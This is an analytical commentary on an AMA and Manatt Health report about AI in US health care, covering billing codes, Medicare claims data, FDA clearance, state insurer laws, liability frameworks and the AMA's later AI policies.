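The AMA and Manatt date the first code for an AI product to 2019 and Medicare's first payment under such a code to 2020. However, Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, a study of claims from 2018 to 2023, dates both the first AI codes and Medicare's coverage of them to 2018. The report probably contains a typing error, with "the first category" code written instead of "the first Category I code". Category I codes are CPT's permanent codes, and the 2018 codes, for a test of the coronary arteries, were temporary. If the report meant Category I, the 2019 code is the one for retinopathy, which came into use in 2021.

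In 2020 Medicare also made its first "new technology add-on payment" for AI. These payments temporarily supplement what a hospital normally receives for an inpatient stay.

In 2021 the AMA's CPT Editorial Panel added Appendix S, which sorts AI services by how much of the work the software does. Assistive software detects clinically relevant data, and the report's example is an algorithm that looks for signs of heart dysfunction in an electrocardiogram (ECG). Augmentative software analyzes or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful result, such as an estimate of how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow. In both cases, a physician or other qualified professional must interpret the output. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself, as the retinopathy system does.

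The line between assistive and augmentative is blurry. According to the report's table, assistive software does not analyze data, but an algorithm that assesses risk from an ECG does analyze data in the ordinary sense.

The autonomous category only partly fits the AMA's position that AI tools "support rather than explicitly replace human decision-making". The system supports the primary care doctor, who still decides whether to order the retinal test and what to do about the result, but it replaces the specialist who would otherwise have read the images.

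The AMA owns the CPT code set and earns income from licensing it, which the report's discussion of payment leaves out. New billable AI services make the code set more valuable to the companies that license it. Doctors also benefit when a code requires a physician's interpretation, because insurers may then pay for that work. The AMA is therefore not neutral when it calls common terminology for AI services "critical", though the categories may still be sensible.

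### Payment and access

The AMA and Manatt argue that unless payment is adequate, AI tools will reach only the practices and health systems that can afford to buy them. Insurance claims allow a partial test of that argument. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched a database of 11 billion claims for codes specific to AI. The FDA had authorized hundreds of AI devices, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, had passed 10,000 claims.

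Use of AI services grew quickly among people on Medicare, the federal program mainly for those 65 and over. Manatt counted 4,135 claims and similar records for these services in 2018 and 157,956 in 2023. The number of patients rose from 2,582 to 104,769, which is still fewer than two in every 1,000 people on Medicare. Nearly 40,000 patients received the ECG analysis, whose code was new in 2023. Manatt thinks a Mayo Clinic trial probably accounts for much of that, so the totals likely overstate the growth in ordinary practice.

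The AMA has good reason to worry about unequal access. Wu and colleagues found in claims data that AI use was much more likely in zip codes that were metropolitan, had higher incomes or had academic medical centers. Practices everywhere could use the same billing codes, so the codes alone did not spread the tools evenly.

A national price did not guarantee wide use either. In 2023 the retinopathy test was the only AI service with a standard Medicare payment, $45.75, while regional contractors set their own prices for the others. Yet between 2018 and 2023 more Medicare patients received the coronary test and the ECG analysis than the retinopathy test. The comparison is imperfect, because the coronary test had a head start of more than two years and the ECG analysis had the Mayo trial. The price may also have been too low to attract many clinics. A practice that tested 500 Medicare patients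 a year would have received about $23,000 to cover the camera, staff time and software.

Both sets of claims end by 2023, so they can't show the effect of later changes in codes and prices. The report already reflects one of these changes, listing the coronary test under a permanent code, 75580.

The argument about payment applies much better to diagnostic tests than to AI in general. Practices do not usually bill insurers separately for an AI scribe's draft or a summary of medical research, yet the AMA's surveys found rapid growth in both uses. An AI scribe can pay for itself in other ways. Afshar and Baumann report that at Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 and costs fell by $4.4 million. In the five-center study, clinicians who adopted AI scribes saw about one more patient every two weeks.

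## Regulation, liability and the report's recommendations

In early 2024 the AMA and Manatt described "significant regulatory gaps" around AI in health care. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and states had no robust rules. Much clinical software fell outside FDA oversight, and HIPAA, the privacy law, dated from 1996. The AMA and Manatt also warned that a tool may perform differently in a clinic than it did in development. They expected health care organizations to keep checking tools after purchase, which is called post-market surveillance.

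Most of these gaps are still open. The report counted President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set federal agencies to work on AI safety, as progress, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Congress still has not passed a comprehensive law.

The federal rule on AI in health records lasted longer. From January 2025, it required developers of certified EHR software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, such as what data a tool uses and how its makers tested it for fairness. This partly addresses Libby's complaint that doctors can't disclose AI they haven't been told about. But the rule does not cover tools that a practice buys separately, and in December 2025 the office that wrote it proposed dropping the requirement.

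HIPAA applies to doctors, insurers and the contractors who handle patient data for them. A practice can therefore use a contract to hold an AI vendor to the law, but a doctor who pastes a patient's history into a consumer chatbot usually has no such contract with the company that runs it.

### What the FDA covers

The AMA and Manatt describe the 692 AI devices on the FDA's October 2023 list as "approved", but well over nine in ten were "cleared". Approval is the FDA's route for the riskiest devices, and the maker must show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. For clearance, the maker only has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A third route, called de novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The retinopathy system went through de novo, although the case study describes it as approved too. The report's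 checklist uses more accurate wording, with an item on whether a tool is "cleared or approved".

The distinction between clearance and approval also affects lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that FDA approval blocks many state-law injury claims over a device's design or warnings. Clearance generally does not block these claims, and most AI devices are cleared rather than approved, so patients have more room to sue their makers.

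The FDA's list passed 1,200 devices in mid-2025, and about three-quarters were still in radiology. Many tools that doctors use never appear on it. Under a 2016 law, clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as an ECG.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
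- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is hard to apply to a language model, which can generate a plausible explanation that has little connection to how it produced its answer. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on these conditions. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

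The FDA is now considering whether AI devices need a new framework, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). In October 2026 the AMA called for "risk-based oversight" of generative AI. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and opposes extra monitoring after sale that isn't based on a product's actual risk. The AMA and Manatt Health report assigned monitoring to health care organizations, but hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, because outsiders struggle to find flaws in an opaque system.

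### State laws on insurers' AI

States have done more to regulate insurers' use of AI. Since January 2025, California has barred health plans from denying care as medically unnecessary based solely on an algorithm, and a physician or other qualified professional must make the decision. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own limits in 2025. An AMA brief on state policy put health plans' use of AI ahead of its other two priorities, transparency and physician liability.

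Even if a law requires a human decision, a reviewer could approve a long list of automated denials in minutes without considering each one carefully. In a June 2026 policy, the AMA partly addressed this by asking health plans to disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed a decision. It also called for audits every year and after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

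State rules may also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The AMA lobbies for state laws, but it has also warned the Senate health committee that fragmented or duplicative rules could slow adoption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*.

### Who is liable when a recommended drug harms a patient

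The report illustrates liability with an example in which an AI tool recommends a drug based on a patient's data, the physician prescribes it, and the patient has an adverse reaction. The AMA and Manatt ask whether the physician, the company that owns the algorithm or the people who built it should be responsible, and they call the law "largely unsettled". The patient might well also sue the hospital or medical group that bought the tool, but the report leaves out this possibility.

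The AMA and Manatt Health expect courts to apply three existing bodies of law, which are malpractice, product liability and ordinary negligence. The details vary by state, but the general rules show roughly how each would work. A bad reaction to a drug does not by itself make anyone liable, because many drugs harm a few patients even when doctors prescribe them correctly.

In a malpractice case, the patient must show that the physician failed to do what a competent physician in the same field would have done, known as the standard of care, and that this failure caused the injury. If an AI tool recommended a drug and the patient's chart listed an allergy to it, the physician should have caught the error, and blaming the software would be a poor defense. The patient's case would be much weaker if the tool relied on an outdated lab result that the physician could not have seen. A hospital that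 employs the physician is generally also liable for the malpractice. The developer would not usually face this kind of claim, because it does not treat patients.

Product liability is mainly a risk for the developer. A patient would argue that the software had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a maker of medical products can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the physician. In Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School says patients may also struggle to learn how the AI works, propose a reasonable alternative design and prove that the AI caused the harm. Physicians and hospitals rarely face product claims because courts generally see them as providing care rather than selling goods.

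Ordinary negligence covers carelessness in other matters. A developer might be negligent if it ignored reports that the tool made dangerous recommendations, and a hospital might be negligent if it installed the tool without connecting it to the allergy list. The physician's choice of drug would normally remain a malpractice question.

Contracts can affect who is liable. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts reasoned the same way, developers could avoid liability through similar license terms. But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do.

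In the 2023 survey, 87% of doctors said it was very or somewhat important that they not be liable for errors made by AI models, and the same share said this about data privacy. Almost as many (86%) wanted their standard malpractice insurance to cover AI, which would protect them without taking away the patient's claim. In the AMA's 2026 survey, doctors ranked liability frameworks first among regulatory priorities.

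### The nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and a 2024 federal rule applies the ban to clinical algorithms, including AI. According to the AMA, physicians have a further duty under the rule to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and mitigate discriminatory harm.

The AMA opposed this part of the rule. The association concedes in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that the final version is "significantly more permissive" than the 2022 proposal, but objects that doctors could face penalties for relying on a tool that turns out to discriminate. A small practice can't audit a vendor's model, but the rule requires only reasonable efforts, and the report's own checklist for practices already includes asking about training data and bias.

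The rule's duty to identify risky tools covers only those that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs. The cost-based algorithm in the report's main example of bias did not use race, so a practice could have met that duty and still missed the bias.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. That decision did not concern algorithms.

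### The AMA's liability framework and the case against it

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework for who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such a clause makes one party to a contract cover another's losses, so a vendor can use it to pass the cost of a lawsuit to the practice that bought its software. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology is outside their control.

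Two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws to put this into practice. Bettelheim lists the main demands:

- Physicians who use an AI product as intended should have protection from liability if it injures a patient.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular AI product should be responsible for harmful errors that result.

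The last demand is the easiest to defend, because a doctor whose employer requires a tool did not choose it and may be unable to check the data behind its advice.

The general shield is harder to justify. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors, puts the responsibility on physicians. Ehrenfeld told Law360 that under the federation's principles the physician would be "solely liable" for harm from these tools, while the AMA wants "shared liability". The federation's emphasis on physicians surprised Cohen, who thought hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly.

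One argument against a liability shield is that it would weaken physicians' incentive to check a tool's recommendations. The physician is often the last person who can stop a bad recommendation, and accurate tools already make people less watchful.

A shield could also leave patients with nobody to sue. If the law protects the physician and the patient can't prove a defect in the software, the developer's insurance won't help, because liability insurance pays only when the insured party is liable. A no-fault fund that compensated patients directly would avoid this problem, but it would need funding.

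The phrase "as intended" would also cause disputes. Developers write the instructions and could require physicians to verify every output. A physician who missed an error would then have used the product incorrectly and lost the protection.

The AMA's insistence that clinical decisions belong to physicians makes its case for shielding them from liability more awkward, because people who make the final decision usually answer for the result. The AMA can fairly reply that physicians may have the final say without being able to see how the software works. This supports protecting them from hidden errors, but not from errors a competent doctor would have noticed. Malpractice law already makes roughly this distinction, although courts may take years to apply it consistently to AI.

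### The four-phase questions

The report's practical advice is a set of about 30 questions, which the AMA and Manatt adapted from the Health AI Partnership, a group of health care organizations. The table below summarizes the questions and applies them to an AI scribe in a family practice.

| Phase | Main questions in the report | Applied to an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| **Identify the problem** | What should AI fix? What would count as success? Which tools exist, and what are their risks? | Doctors finish notes at night. Success might mean 15 minutes less note time a day in the EHR's logs. |
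| **Evaluate** | What is the evidence? What data trained the tool? How does it protect data? Who is liable? What does it cost? | Has a randomized trial tested this product? May the vendor train its models on recordings? Does the contract make the practice pay the vendor's legal costs? |
| **Implement** | How will users learn the tool and report errors? How does it fit the workflow? Could it be biased? | Who asks patients for permission to record? Does the scribe work as well for patients with strong accents? |
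| **Manage** | Who hears about updates? Is the tool still accurate, fair and worth the money? | Does a monthly sample of notes show omissions? Did the last software update change the results? |

A practice that worked through these questions would avoid many bad purchases. The second phase would have exposed the weaknesses of the Suki study. The fourth phase is useful because a tool's accuracy can decline as patients or software change, even if the practice does nothing differently.

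However, the AMA and Manatt do not say what would be an acceptable answer to any of their questions. For example, they ask what evidence a vendor provides but not how much is enough. The makers of both scribes in the UCLA trial could cite a randomized study, though only one product saved a measurable amount of time. A practice has to decide for itself how much time saved justifies the price and what error rate is too high, preferably before the sales presentation.

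The report also leaves all the questions to a mixed team rather than assigning any to a particular person, so each member could assume that someone else is reading the error reports. In the 2023 survey, 86% of physicians wanted either to be responsible for adopting AI tools or to be consulted, which is a much smaller role.

The AMA and Manatt recommend that individual doctors get foundational training in AI and raise concerns about the AI tools used where they work. Nicholson Price and colleagues gave more specific advice in *JAMA* in 2019. According to Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they suggested that physicians learn when to apply an available algorithm and how much confidence to place in it. That would be more useful to a doctor treating a patient than a general course on machine learning.

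### What the AMA did next

The report ends with four AMA commitments: to develop principles for AI, support state and federal policy, collaborate with health and technology leaders, and educate physicians. The commitments have no deadlines or measurable targets, which makes them easy to meet, but the AMA has done a good deal of work on each.

In 2025 the AMA and Manatt published a governance toolkit that fills one of the report's gaps. According to the AMA, the first step is to establish executive accountability. The next steps are to form a working group, assess current policies and write new ones for AI.

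The AMA also set a stricter standard for evidence that year, calling for clinical AI tools to explain their outputs in terms physicians can understand. Third parties, not developers, should judge whether the explanations are good enough, according to Hearing Review. Under the policy, developers' intellectual property should not override transparency. Meeting this standard does not replace testing a tool's accuracy.

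In October 2025 the AMA opened a Center for Digital Health and AI. JUCM reports that the AMA will use the center to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for clinical decision support tools. In June 2026 delegates backed that work with a policy on how such tools should cite and evaluate evidence. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes AMA plans that include telling physicians the source and grade of the evidence behind a recommendation, which would help a doctor who asks an AI service about an unfamiliar field.

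The AMA's later statements deal with AI that does more of a doctor's work. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) argues that medicine must evolve with the technology while physicians keep the profession's core responsibilities. In October 2026, the AMA released a governance framework for AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little supervision (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*). In November, it adopted the position that AI cannot hold a physician's license. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* describes this as a clear line between a tool and the practice of medicine.

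Some policymakers are more willing to let AI act without a doctor. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe drugs if a state permits it and the FDA has authorized the product. Supporters of such plans argue that many patients have trouble seeing a doctor and run out of medication. The AMA has a stake because its members would lose work to such systems. The retinopathy trial suggests that whether AI can safely act alone depends on the task, and the AMA has already accepted one type of autonomous diagnosis by giving it a billing code.

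These systems also change the report's liability example. If software both recommends and prescribes the drug, no individual physician has made a decision for a malpractice court to examine. The patient would then rely mainly on product liability and negligence law. The AMA wants more of the responsibility to fall under these areas of law, but patients may find it harder to win such claims.
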